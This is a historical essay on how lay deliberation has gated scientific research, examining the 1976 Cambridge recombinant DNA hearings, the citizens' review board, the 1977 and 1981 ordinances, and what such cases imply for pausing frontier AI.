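# When Lay Deliberation Has Gated Scientific Research, and What That Implies for Frontier AI

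## What does it mean for lay people to gate research?

Public authorities have sometimes let people with no training in a field help decide whether research in that field may go ahead. Residents have argued with scientists at city hearings, small panels of citizens have questioned expert witnesses and written verdicts, and some committees that review experiments reserve seats for non-scientists. In the best-known early case, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, placed a moratorium in 1976 on work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different sources. The question of lay involvement now comes up for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them, because many people want that work to slow down or stop. It would help to know whether lay people have held back a fast-moving field before, and how they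 did it.

How often lay people have gated research depends on what one counts, and the key terms are used loosely. A moratorium should mean a temporary halt, voluntary or legally required, on a defined kind of research. Cook-Deegan points out in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission considering human cloning, that people also use the word for "a ban I don't want to call a ban". "Public involvement" is used even more loosely.

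### Lay people and lay deliberation

Lay people are those who take part in a decision about research without specializing in it or earning their living from it. A bridge engineer is a lay person when the subject is gene splicing. The press officer of a biotechnology company is not, even if she knows no more biology than the engineer, because her salary depends on the research.

Lay deliberation is a process in which lay people hear evidence, question witnesses, discuss what they have heard and reach a stated judgement. An opinion poll does not qualify, because it only collects opinions people already hold. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) calls this consultation, in which information flows from the public to the sponsor of the exercise. In communication, it flows from the sponsor to the public. Information flows both ways only in participation, where the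 exchange can change the opinions of everyone involved, including the sponsor.

Farrell, Curato and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberative Mini-Publics*, similarly distinguish polls, which record existing views, from processes that give people time to learn and weigh evidence before making a joint recommendation. In their account, experts attend as witnesses and never as members. Campaigners and industry groups may also speak, provided the members know that they are not independent experts. Whoever picks the witnesses can steer the result, and on contentious subjects the paper calls for an advisory group to vet both the experts and the briefing material.

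Farrell and colleagues also treat selection by lottery as essential. That requirement is too strict for a history of research control, because officials have often chosen the lay members themselves. This weakens a panel's claim to represent its community, but its members can still listen, argue and reach a judgement.

Several other restraints on research superficially resemble lay deliberation. One is the pause that scientists impose on themselves. In July 1974 a committee under the Stanford biologist Paul Berg called for a halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. The halt led to a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, whose 150 invited participants were mainly molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and 16 reporters. On the day it ended, an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical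 research, adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work. Cook-Deegan knows of no breach of the voluntary halt. That restraint is impressive, but specialists both proposed the halt and negotiated its end.

The NIH committee began as a group of technical experts, so it was not a lay process, even if its members were public-spirited. It moved closer to one when the NIH later added nonscientists.

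Elections and lobbying can also open or close a field without deliberation in the sense meant here. After Republicans won the 1994 congressional elections, Congress barred the NIH from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. By contrast, Congress never passed a federal law on recombinant DNA, though one looked inevitable in early 1977. Scientists had lobbied hard against it, but Cook-Deegan also credits the growing belief that the hazards were low, the first successes in cloning useful genes, and the NIH committee's work.

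### Five forms

Five kinds of lay process recur in disputes over research.

- At a public hearing, officials invite residents and witnesses to speak before the officials decide. It amounts to lay deliberation when the people who will vote, usually councillors without scientific training, question the witnesses and argue among themselves. If residents simply take turns at a microphone and go home, it is consultation.
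- A one-off citizen panel is a small group that an authority appoints to study a single dispute and report on it.
- A consensus conference is a Danish format in which a small lay panel questions experts in public and then writes a joint report.
- A citizens' assembly is a larger body, chosen by lottery to mirror the population, that meets over weeks or months and makes recommendations. A citizens' jury is a smaller and shorter version.
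- A permanent committee with lay members reviews proposals as they arrive, year after year, with specialists and non-specialists voting side by side.

Deliberative processes that select participants by lottery have become common. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gathered close to 300 examples, just over half of them local and only 15 per cent national. It singles out urban planning, health, the environment, infrastructure and strategic planning as subjects, but not whether a line of research may proceed. The report recommends at least four full days of in-person meetings, which gives some idea of how much time a considered judgement takes.

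### Where a gate gets its force

A gate is a point that research cannot lawfully or practically pass without a decision that a lay process makes or strongly shapes. The process usually gets its force from the law, from public money, or from the damage that defying it would do to someone's career or standing.

Legal authority usually applies to a site or a licence. A city may refuse a building permit, or a regulator may refuse to license an experiment. When Cook-Deegan wrote, a British authority licensed research on human embryos but could not license genetic changes to the germ line (eggs, sperm and early embryos), which descendants would inherit. Germany had gone further and made such changes a crime. These laws apply to everyone within the territory, regardless of who funds the work, but to no one outside it.

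Withholding public funding restricts only the researchers who depend on it. For most of the period from 1974 to 1997, the US government refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation and most research that put fetuses at more than minimal risk. Private clinics carried on, as legislators knew they would.

Political and reputational pressure is harder to see than law or funding conditions, but it sometimes works where they do not apply. Privately funded laboratories followed the NIH rules on recombinant DNA voluntarily, in part because a scandal could have turned the public against the whole field. In 1980 the physician Martin Cline broke US rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, but Cook-Deegan judged that the main damage was to his reputation. These consequences came after he had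 treated the patients, and fear of a damaged reputation does little to stop a researcher who expects to be proved right.

Many lay processes have none of these behind them and are only advisory, so someone else is free to ignore their conclusions. Farrell and colleagues report that scholars disagree over whether such bodies' recommendations should bind governments, and they warn that a sponsor can adopt the recommendations it likes and drop the rest. They propose settling beforehand how the sponsor will treat the results. The OECD likewise wants the authority to commit publicly to "responding to or acting on" them, but an authority can respond by publishing a refusal. An advisory body becomes a gate in practice only when the person it advises would face real consequences for rejecting its advice.

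### What can happen to the research

The research can stop, be delayed, go ahead on conditions, or continue unchanged. These outcomes can overlap, because a condition can cause a delay. In early 1977, for example, NIH rules delayed the biologist Axel Ullrich at the University of California, San Francisco, by a matter of weeks. He had cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified, and on 19 March he destroyed the bacteria that held the gene. He then cloned it again with a different carrier, which the NIH certified on 18 April, and his laboratory's directors announced the result on 23 May.

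A delay can also become a ban without anyone choosing one. US regulations once required a national Ethics Advisory Board to review any research on in vitro fertilisation before it could receive federal funding. The government let the board lapse in 1980 and never replaced it. With no board to approve research, the review requirement worked as a ban on federal funding until Congress removed it in 1993.

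One decision may also affect groups of researchers differently. That one stopped federal money but had little effect on private clinics, so it makes sense to record the outcome separately for each group.

### Three tests

News reports and later histories tend to credit a vote or verdict with whatever followed it. Three questions help check whether it deserves that credit in each case, including those where lay people seem to have won outright.

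The readiness test is whether any research was ready to run when the restriction took effect. In the 1980s and early 1990s, governments easily banned inherited genetic changes in humans because no one could make them safely or reliably. Cook-Deegan calls those bans largely academic until 1995, when researchers proposed a concrete protocol for avoiding disease in mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry a few genes of their own. A ban on something no one can yet do does not stop an experiment, though it may matter later by discouraging people from entering the field or by still being in force when the technique arrives.

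The influence test is whether someone with authority acted because of the lay judgement, or would have done the same anyway. Researchers usually compare the citizens' recommendations with later laws and plans and count the matches, but Vrydagh (2022) points out in *Measuring the impact of consultative citizen participation* that a match may only mean the politicians already agreed. He therefore uses party programmes, policy agendas and interviews to establish what decision-makers wanted before the citizens met, and afterwards talks to the people who handled the recommendations. He distinguishes advice that coincides with existing plans, adds something to them, introduces a new idea, reverses a policy, or persuades decision-makers to abandon a plan, as when lay judgement stops research.

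That group may be nearly empty. In *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, Pfeffer (2026) asked a similar question about 488 recommendations from six climate assemblies in Western Europe, using more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys. In France, where the president had promised to pass the proposals on "without filter", about one recommendation in three had some effect, often in weakened form. The other five assemblies had little or no effect. Among the recommendations without effect, governments ignored or rejected roughly six in ten, and about four in ten added little to what was already planned. Pfeffer found no recommendation that stopped a government plan. These assemblies were asked to propose climate measures, which is different from deciding whether to approve a laboratory. Even so, the result is a good reason to want positive evidence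 before crediting lay people with halting research.

The displacement test is whether the work stopped or moved to a place where it was allowed. When federal money for research on in vitro fertilisation stopped, private centres continued it with patients' fees and donations. A congressional research office concluded in 1988 that the government had thereby given up its most direct means of influencing how the field developed. Cline went abroad and treated one patient in Israel and one in Italy in July 1980. The review committee at his own university rejected his proposal the day after he finished. Displacement is seldom total, because moving takes time, staff and equipment, and some researchers will give up instead. The test should therefore establish how much of the work continued elsewhere, and under what rules.

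### An invented example

Suppose a university asks a city in January to approve a laboratory for work on dangerous microbes. The building will be ready the following January. The council appoints twelve residents, who hear witnesses on six evenings and recommend that no work begin for six months while the city writes safety rules. The council agrees in May, and the newspapers report that residents have halted the research.

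The halt expires in November, two months before the laboratory opens, so the scientists lose no laboratory time. It might have hindered them in other ways, for instance if a supplier refused to deliver equipment while the matter was unsettled, but that would need to be checked. The process did produce rules, so it is most accurate to say that the city allowed the research on conditions.

Now suppose the city's health officer had drafted those rules in December and the mayor had already promised to adopt them. The residents added only a yearly inspection by an outsider, so they probably deserve little credit for the rest. Meanwhile, one research group that dislikes the rules rents space in the next town and starts its experiments in September, four months earlier than it could have at home. The rules and inspections don't protect the people who live near its new lab.

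The verdict would be different if the laboratory had been open and busy in May, because the same council vote would then have left it idle for six months.

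## What did the Cambridge hearings of 1976 stop, and for how long?

In July 1976 the Cambridge city council asked Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to pause the riskier kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. Both universities agreed, and the pause lasted seven months, until the council passed the first local law in the United States on recombinant DNA research. The law allowed the work under conditions recommended by a board of residents. Scientists lost much less than seven months of laboratory time, because few of the laboratories covered by the pause were ready to run.

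### Recombinant DNA and the federal rules

To make recombinant DNA, biologists cut a piece of DNA out of one organism, join it to a carrier such as a virus or a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the carrier into a host cell. The host then copies the foreign DNA along with its own. The usual host was *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that laboratories had studied for decades. It also lives in the human gut, so many of the fears about the technique were that an escaped bacterium with a harmful gene might settle in people.

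In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) traces the alarm to June 1971, when Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, telephoned the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg. Berg was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters, and one of his students was interested in growing the virus's DNA in bacteria. Pollack objected to putting such genes into a microbe that grows in the gut. Three years later Berg led the call for a voluntary halt.

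The Asilomar conference of February 1975 ended that halt. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the participants concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should proceed under strict guidelines. They wanted precautions to match the estimated hazard of each experiment, starting strict and loosening only if the assessment of the risk changed. Physical containment would keep organisms inside the laboratory, and biological containment would use hosts and carriers with little ability to survive outside it.

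The NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines, which it released on 23 June 1976. They prohibited the experiments that seemed most dangerous and set four levels of physical containment for the rest. Time's *Doomsday*, a 1977 article, and Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by a group of activist scientists in Boston, described the levels for general readers:

- P1 meant standard laboratory precautions, which were enough for work such as putting harmless bacterial genes into *E. coli*.
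- P2 was somewhat stricter.
- P3 required controlled access, a biohazard sign on the door during experiments, and negative air pressure, so that air flows into the work area and not out of it.
- P4 added air locks, showers and changing rooms for staff, and treatment of waste and outgoing air.

Biological containment had its own scale. EK2, the level that mattered most in Cambridge, required a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* and an NIH-certified carrier. Distillations' *The People vs. Recombinant DNA* (2025), a history podcast with recordings from the time, explains that detergent, bile and sunlight all killed the weakened bacteria. They were so unlikely to live long in a person or a sewer.

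The guidelines were conditions on NIH money, so they did not bind privately funded laboratories.

### Harvard's plan and the two hearings

In the spring of 1976, Harvard's plan to convert two rooms into a P3 laboratory became known. *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape* (Leber 2025), a historian's study of how people recorded and remembered the dispute, credits the plan to the molecular biologist Mark Ptashne and puts the NIH's contribution at $500,000. Some of Harvard's own biologists protested, above all Ruth Hubbard and her husband George Wald, a Nobel laureate. Wald objected partly to the building, which he described as 50 years old and full of ants that nobody could get rid of. He wanted the laboratory in a thinly populated area.

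The *Boston Phoenix*, a local weekly, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover on 8 June. Leber writes that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned about the plan from the *Phoenix* and talked to Hubbard and Wald before proposing a hearing. In the Distillations account, he heard about it from a councillor, Barbara Ackermann, who had attended a meeting at Harvard the day after seeing *The Andromeda Strain*, a film about a deadly microbe from space. Both versions may be true. The council voted unanimously to hold a public hearing.

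The hearing took place on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines. Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, brought them with her. *Hypothetical Risk*, MIT's film of the proceedings, records Vellucci telling the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning scientific abbreviations. He asked whether anyone could guarantee that the experiments carried no risk. Ptashne answered that no recombinant DNA experiment had ever produced a known dangerous organism. David Clem, a councillor, asked Ptashne what he would do if one did. Ptashne replied that the probability was extraordinarily low, smaller than the risk of crossing a street, and Clem told him that he had not answered the question.

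Clem later said he soon realised he could not evaluate the scientific risk himself. He looked instead at how the guidelines had come about, and asked Singer whether she believed in civilian control of the military. He meant that people with an interest in an activity should not regulate it. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist who testified against the research, compared the guidelines to tobacco safety rules written by the tobacco industry. Fair or not, the comparison gave the councillors a question they were competent to judge.

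Scientists elsewhere intervened. Writing as a pioneer of the method and one of the first to raise concerns about it, Berg (1976) argued in a letter to the mayor and council on 2 July that the research would bring far-reaching benefits. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, also wrote. According to Leber, both men feared that Vellucci would ban the research altogether.

Science for the People complained that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides at both hearings. The complaint is serious, because Farrell and colleagues recommend that an independent group vet witnesses to avoid this problem. Even so, the councillors heard strong criticism from Hubbard and King, and the recordings show them pressing Harvard's witnesses hard. The hearings were lay deliberation in the sense that the people who would vote questioned experts and argued before deciding.

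### A pause by consent

Vellucci proposed that the city insist that no recombinant DNA experiments be done for at least two years. Ptashne told him that this would stop virtually every experiment in Harvard's biochemistry department and about half of those in biology, including work that no one considered dangerous. After the second hearing, on 7 July, the council voted five to four for a much narrower measure, a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment. It also called for a citizens' board to study the hazards.

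The moratorium almost certainly allowed recombinant DNA research at lower containment levels to continue, although later accounts often describe it as a halt to all such research. These include Leber's account and Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a student newspaper report written after the moratorium had ended. Science for the People, which wanted a complete ban, complained within weeks of the vote that lower-level work was continuing at Harvard and MIT. Its members thought this work might be more dangerous, because it took place without physical barriers and nobody had measured whether it was safer. Time described a moratorium on P3 research, and the city later asked its board to consider only proposed P3 work.

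The moratorium also seems to have had no legal force. Time reported that Harvard and MIT "agreed" to it at the council's request. The phrase "good faith" fits a promise better than an order, and none of the accounts mentions a penalty. In September the council voted unanimously to extend it for another three months, partly because it wanted to see an NIH environmental impact statement first. Strike reported in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research* that Daniel Hayes, by then the board's chairman, called the extension "mutually-agreed upon" by his group and the university scientists. Hayes had presented it to the council as already settled. Bob Neer, a resident who later worked on the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day (2026) that the scientists had paused voluntarily.

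Some newspapers reported a ban, and two recent retellings state that Harvard needed the city's permission to build, but neither names a permit. The city manager asked the universities to send the health and building commissioners their plans for changes to containment facilities, which suggests that he could not demand them.

The universities' consent was not entirely free. Four councillors had voted against even the three-month pause, but the mayor wanted two years, and the council could pass an ordinance if the universities refused to cooperate. Agreeing to wait was safer, and Harvard gave up little by doing so because it had no finished P3 laboratory to leave idle.

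The scientists' restraint may also have worked against them. Neer recalled residents reasoning that scientists would not accept limits unless something was wrong. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, thought the voluntary halt of 1974 had itself put scientific freedom at risk.

### The review board

The council left it to the city manager, James Sullivan, to create the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In his letter of 6 August announcing its members, he explained why he had rejected two other designs (City of Cambridge, 1976).

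One proposal called for a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan thought the partisans would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members, and told reporters the result would resemble a "debating society". Others wanted a board of biologists and geneticists. Sullivan answered that the issue had reached the city because scientists disagreed about the hazards, and that it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He therefore approached residents "from different walks of life" who could put public safety first.

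Sullivan's appointees were not a random sample of the city, and they had more medical knowledge than the board's reputation suggests, although none did research in the field. John Brusch was a physician certified in infectious diseases, and Constance Hughes was a public health nurse and social worker. Cornelia Wheeler had chaired the council's health and hospitals committee, and Sister Mary Lucille Banach was secretary to a hospital's board. Francis Comunale, the first chairman, was the city's commissioner of health and hospitals. Hayes was a businessman and former mayor, Mary Nicoloro served on a neighbourhood citizens' committee, and William LeMessurier was a structural engineer.

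Sources disagree about how many people served on the board. The digitised copy of the letter lists eight names, numbered one to nine with the fourth missing. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* identifies the missing person as Sheldon Krimsky, associate director of a programme on urban and environmental policy at Tufts University, so Sullivan appointed nine. Hayes had replaced Comunale as chair by September, and by January the *Harvard Crimson*, the university's student newspaper, was describing a board of eight. Comunale's departure would explain the difference, since the city had only an acting health commissioner by then. Distillations and Cambridge Day both give seven, which is harder to explain because neither lists all the members.

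The board was formally only an advisory body. Sullivan asked it to consider whether the proposed P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge, and to advise the commissioner of health and hospitals. It could request reports and laboratory plans from the universities and, with the manager's approval, hire consultants. It could not stop an experiment, and the commissioner and the council were free to reject its advice.

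Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took more than four. Its members met twice a week and modelled their procedure on a jury, with arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The combined time is several times the OECD's recommended minimum of four days. One member compared the final stage to a trial in which jurors reach agreement by wearing one another out.

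The board reported to the commissioner on 21 December 1976, and its recommendations went to the council on 5 January 1977. It unanimously concluded that P3 research could proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra conditions. Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, found that leading scientists on both sides admired the board's work. Wald, who still opposed the research, said the board had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biochemist who had debated Wald in public, was also impressed. His one reservation was that the board wanted EK2 bacteria in every P3 experiment, a combination he thought would be safe enough for P4 work.

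Hayes replied that members expected some P4 experiments to be reclassified as P3 in future, and that the requirement added caution "at not much trouble to the researcher". The idea came from a University of Michigan study. Hayes said the board had taken its other extra conditions from existing reports too, so its members had mostly selected precautions rather than inventing them.

### The ordinance of February 1977

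Vellucci asked the council to extend the moratorium by 90 days, and it granted 30. On 7 February the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none.

The ordinance first required everyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, including later amendments. This closed the gap for privately funded work within Cambridge. The ordinance then added the board's conditions:

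- Each institution had to write a manual of its procedures at every level of containment, submit it to a city committee for review, and train all laboratory staff in safety.
- The NIH already required institutions to have their own biohazards committees. In Cambridge these were also to include technicians and at least one community member with no tie to the institution, whom the city's Health Policy Board should approve.
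- Every P3 experiment had to use bacteria and carriers certified at EK2 or better.
- Institutions had to check the purity of their host strains and test the organisms they created for resistance to common antibiotics.
- They had to try, as far as the technology allowed, to find out whether the host bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers, for example by examining the workers' gut bacteria.
- They had to investigate any unusual illness among those workers and report it in detail to the health commissioner.

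The ordinance created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to enforce these rules. Its members were the health commissioner, the head or another member of the Health Policy Board, and at least three people chosen by the city manager. No seats were reserved for lay people. The committee had to review every research proposal in the city, inspect laboratories, and set up a way for staff to report violations. It was to check that proposals complied with the rules, and the ordinance gave it no separate power to refuse a compliant experiment because it objected to the purpose.

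Premises used for P2 and P3 experiments also had to be effectively free of rodents and insects, which addressed Wald's remarks about the ants.

The strictest clause barred anything that the NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2, so no one could do P4 work in Cambridge. The council adopted federal standards, but if the NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment below the one in its guidelines of June 1976, the city committee had to review and approve the experiment before it could go ahead at the lower level in Cambridge.

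Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, or $73,000 over a full year, which a wealthy university could have paid. The serious threat was that the health commissioner could also close the facility where the violation occurred. The moratorium had relied on researchers keeping a promise, but from February 1977 it was illegal to ignore the city's rules.

The final meeting was stormy, but the outcome was not in much doubt. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that all eight of the board's proposals passed easily. After his amendment to ban the research failed, Vellucci voted for the ordinance with everyone else, but filed an affidavit stating that he strongly opposed it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*, the fiercest argument was about who would pay for the new committee. Vellucci thought Harvard and MIT should pay its expenses, which he put at $11,000 to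 $24,000 a year. Another councillor, Francis Duehay, saw a conflict of interest in having the institutions fund their own regulator.

### How much work stopped

Judged by when Harvard's new P3 laboratory was ready, the moratorium did little to delay the university's research. In January 1977 an associate dean, Richard Leahy, said the laboratory would not be ready until May or early June. The moratorium ended at least three months before then. The reports give no reason for the long construction, but uncertainty about the city's decision might have slowed it, in which case part of the wait should count as an effect of the hearings. Harvard never used the laboratory for its intended purpose, because by the time it was finished the NIH had relaxed its rules and Ptashne could work in an ordinary laboratory.

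The moratorium did delay MIT, where some P3 laboratories had been ready since late December 1976 and could not start for about six weeks. The true delay was probably somewhat longer, because the city committee still had to review all proposals after the vote, and the councillors had only just been arguing over how to fund the committee.

Many Harvard professors nevertheless believed that they had lost ground. In the spring of 1977, Chira reported, University of California researchers made a discovery that workers in a Harvard laboratory said they could have pursued without the ban. This may well have been the cloning of the rat insulin gene, which Axel Ullrich and his colleagues in San Francisco announced in May. But the Cambridge moratorium had ended on 7 February, and Harvard still had no P3 laboratory. The federal containment rules and the unfinished building were enough to hold back Harvard's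 P3 work with mammalian genes during those months. The professors were right only if they would otherwise have worked at MIT in the meantime, or if the hearings had delayed their own laboratory.

The effect was immediate for Tom Maniatis, who had just become an assistant professor at Harvard and was trying to clone the rabbit genes for globin, part of the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. "I never moved into the lab," he recalls in *Tom Maniatis*, a profile by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology. Watson offered him space at Cold Spring Harbor, where he and four others worked in a former kitchen. There they made the first full-length DNA copy of a mammalian messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions for making a protein.

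The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) then offered Maniatis a post. He was reluctant until he read in the *New York Times* that Cambridge had extended its moratorium, and he left for California a month later. At Caltech, where he stayed from 1977 to 1981, he developed methods for building libraries of all the genes in an organism. The profile writer judged this to be probably the most productive time of his career.

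This is a clear case of displacement. The experiments continued at Caltech, and the move may even have sped them up, since Maniatis escaped the teaching and committee work of a new professor. The federal rules also applied in California, so his group had to build a special laboratory with an anteroom for changing clothes, and sterilise everything that went in or out. But he was no longer subject to Cambridge's extra precautions.

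His departure is weaker evidence of the moratorium's harm than it seems. Harvard had no finished P3 laboratory for him in 1976, so he would probably have had to wait or work elsewhere anyway. The departmental profile says he returned when the moratorium was lifted "a few years later", but the moratorium ended in February 1977 and he stayed at Caltech for four more years, so something other than the council must have kept him there. He is also a single case, and no one seems to have counted how many other researchers left or decided not to come.

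Ackermann, who guided the board's proposals through the council, defended the result by arguing that the city could not stop the research. Scientists who could not do it in their laboratories, she said, would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

### What the lay judgement changed

The influence test gives different results for the pause and for the rules. Elected councillors imposed the pause after hearing the scientists argue. Harvard was ready to proceed under the NIH guidelines and had not asked for a delay, so without the vote, P3 work at MIT probably would not have waited until February. The councillors did interrupt the research, but only briefly.

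The board's main conclusion, that the research could continue, matched what the NIH, Harvard and MIT already wanted. The board changed policy through the conditions it attached. Without it, federally funded scientists at Harvard and MIT would still have had to follow the NIH guidelines, but they would not have needed EK2 bacteria in every P3 experiment, and the city would have had no committee to inspect them. Privately funded work would have remained unregulated. In Vrydagh's terms, the board added to an existing plan. It also persuaded a council that had split five to four in July to vote unanimously in February, and the ordinance incorporated the board's report by name. Although its mandate was only to advise, the board had become a gate in practice.

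Leber argues that historians and activists have exaggerated the importance of the episode. He points out that the ordinance largely followed the federal guidelines and that much of the later literature draws on an oral history collection at MIT that put Cambridge at the centre of the national debate. Krimsky, a member of the board, wrote one of the standard histories, and reviewers accused him of bias. The ordinance and the newspaper reports of the time support Leber's view. Even so, the ordinance did something new by turning voluntary conditions on research funding into local law.

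Some critics objected that the process was too timid. King told GBH News (*Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026) that he would have liked stronger rules, but he regarded the ones adopted as a step forward for public and occupational health. The geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA at Harvard in those years, thinks the debate dwelt on accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. That is partly because the board's instructions confined it to public health in Cambridge and to one level of containment.

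Critics also questioned Vellucci's motives. He had fought Harvard for years over its tax privileges and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a parking lot. Time wrote that he used the furor over DNA "to badger his old foe". His rhetoric was also easy to criticize. He warned that a Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory, and in August he compared the danger to the mysterious disease that had just killed people at an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. He also demanded a "100 per cent guarantee" of safety, which no scientist could give for any experiment.

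He may also have been sincere. King recalled that many of Vellucci's relatives worked in the university's biology laboratories, some washing glassware, and they would have been among the first people exposed to an accident. Vellucci also argued that because Nobel laureates disagreed, a layman had to decide, and he would side with those who had doubts.

Mayor Vellucci's feud did not determine the result. Clem told GBH News that sending the question to a board took it away from grandstanding politicians, including himself and his colleagues, and slowed everything down. The board then spent 100 hours on the evidence and reached a conclusion that Vellucci disliked. Its members negotiated the September extension with the scientists before taking it to the council, and Hayes joked that the mayor was welcome to claim the credit. The council later rejected Vellucci's request for 90 more days and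 then his request for a complete ban.

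## What became of the Cambridge rules after 1977?

The ordinance of February 1977 created a committee to review and inspect recombinant DNA research in the city. That committee still exists, now as the Cambridge Biosafety Committee. Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, told Cambridge Day in 2026 that 130 companies held permits for biological research there. No history of the committee records that it ever refused a permit. The committee nearly disappeared within three years, and the city repealed its own rules by accident. Cambridge did once forbid research already under way, but that research was on nerve gas, and the health commissioner gave the order.

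### Harvard's laboratory and the committee's decline

The earliest complaints were that the ordinance's wording ruled out some experiments before the committee could consider them. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of local regulation around Boston, quotes the MIT virologist David Baltimore telling his provost about research that was "legal by NIH" standards but forbidden in Cambridge. "We need to be cloning now," Baltimore wrote. Melvin Chalfen, the city's new health commissioner, acknowledged that many biologists felt "severely handicapped" compared with colleagues elsewhere. But he thought that if suitably safe organisms did not yet exist, scientists had "a motivation to create them".

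Some research left the city. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard molecular biologist, feared that the rules would delay his group, so he did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. This is better evidence that the rules displaced research than Tom Maniatis's move to Caltech, because Gilbert went abroad specifically to avoid the delays and kept his post at Harvard.

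In October 1978, the committee inspected the P3 laboratory that had started the dispute, more than a year after Harvard had expected to open it. As Chira reported in *Cambridge Biohazards Group Inspects Recently Constructed DNA Laboratory*, members toured the $600,000 facility and questioned Harvard's safety officer closely about accidents and the waste filtration system. The chairman, Donald Dressler, thought the precautions were extensive, but said the committee had to consider even improbable events such as vandalism. The committee approved the laboratory within days, according to Chira's *Send In The Clones* (1978).

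The NIH was about to relax its guidelines, so the laboratory was already nearly redundant. Gilbert, who supervised it, hoped scientists would find some use for it.

The looser federal rules did not automatically apply in Cambridge, because the ordinance required the committee's approval first. One scientist predicted another confrontation between Harvard and the city, but the later histories do not mention one. The city may already have lost the power to require that approval. Scheffler found that an ordinance passed in 1978 had inadvertently repealed the recombinant DNA rules. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains that this happened because the city had left the rules out of its annually published bylaws.

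The committee was also running out of members. In the spring of 1979 its chair reported that there would be "no duly constituted committee" to enforce the rules. Harvard and MIT still had to follow the NIH guidelines to keep their grants, which may be why nobody noticed that the city's law had lapsed.

### Biogen and the ordinance of 1981

In 1980 Biogen, a Swiss-based genetic engineering firm that Gilbert had co-founded, proposed a laboratory in East Cambridge. Its letter of inquiry revealed that the city had no recombinant DNA rules in force, a mistake the company had an interest in correcting. James Sullivan, still the city manager, revived the committee and told it "not to obstruct such activity" but to establish guidelines. The city also recalled the 1976 review board, and the two bodies held a joint hearing that autumn.

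Biogen planned to work on a scale that the 1977 ordinance was not designed for. University scientists usually grew bacteria in volumes of less than ten litres, but a pilot plant needed at least ten times as much, and full-scale production needed thousands of litres. Alfred Vellucci, no longer mayor but still a councillor, asked whether Biogen would dump its waste in the sewers. Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the review board, wanted companies to pay for independent monitoring of their waste water. Another former member of the board, who lived in East Cambridge, said that her neighbours were "very, very frightened".

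The board then discovered that many of the buildings near the site used wooden sewer pipes that were more than a century old and known for leaking into basements. Biogen said it would sterilise its waste before releasing it into the sewer. This is the clearest example of lay questions affecting a project's design, although the company may have planned to do this anyway.

Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a full review of its permit every year, because the city could then have closed a plant on which the company had spent millions of dollars. The city settled for an annual inspection.

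The council passed the new ordinance in April 1981 by eight votes to one, after three hours of debate. The Harvard Crimson reported that it allowed large-scale work under the NIH guidelines and required health checks for employees and advance warning of riskier research. Councillor Saundra Graham asked, "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" An amendment settled that argument, which dated from 1977, by making companies and universities share the cost of a professional enforcement staff. Vellucci cast the only vote against the ordinance, saying that DNA work did not belong in a city of 100,000 people.

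Vellucci's opposition did not last. The chief executive of another company, the Genetics Institute, recalled that when it applied in 1982, Vellucci privately told him to expect harsh criticism at the public hearing but added, "don't worry I want you here". Cambridge had lost much of its manufacturing, and a new state limit on property taxes had made commercial development more attractive. That year, no residents came to oppose Biogen's application for a pilot plant. In June a technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president had to take water samples from nearby sewers. The plant opened a year later.

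The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), the amended ordinance, keeps the ban on the highest containment level. Every user of recombinant DNA needs a permit from the health commissioner, with the committee's approval. The commissioner can close a laboratory at once if a violation creates a severe danger, but can otherwise revoke a permit only after a hearing and a finding that the holder has materially failed to comply. The ordinance is much looser about federal changes than the 1977 rules were, since a change to the NIH guidelines now takes effect in Cambridge unless the commissioner acts within sixty days.

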